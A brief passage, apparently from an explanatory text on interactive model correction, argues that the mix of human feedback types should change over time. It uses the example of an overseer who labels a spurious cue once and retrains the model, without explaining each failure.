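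The split should also change over time. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* notes that always picking the feedback with the best ratio of benefit to cost isn't generally the best plan over many steps, because each piece of feedback changes the value of the next. If eight of the first ten explanations cite the same spurious cue, the overseer should stop explaining, label the concept once, and retrain the model before reading more failures.
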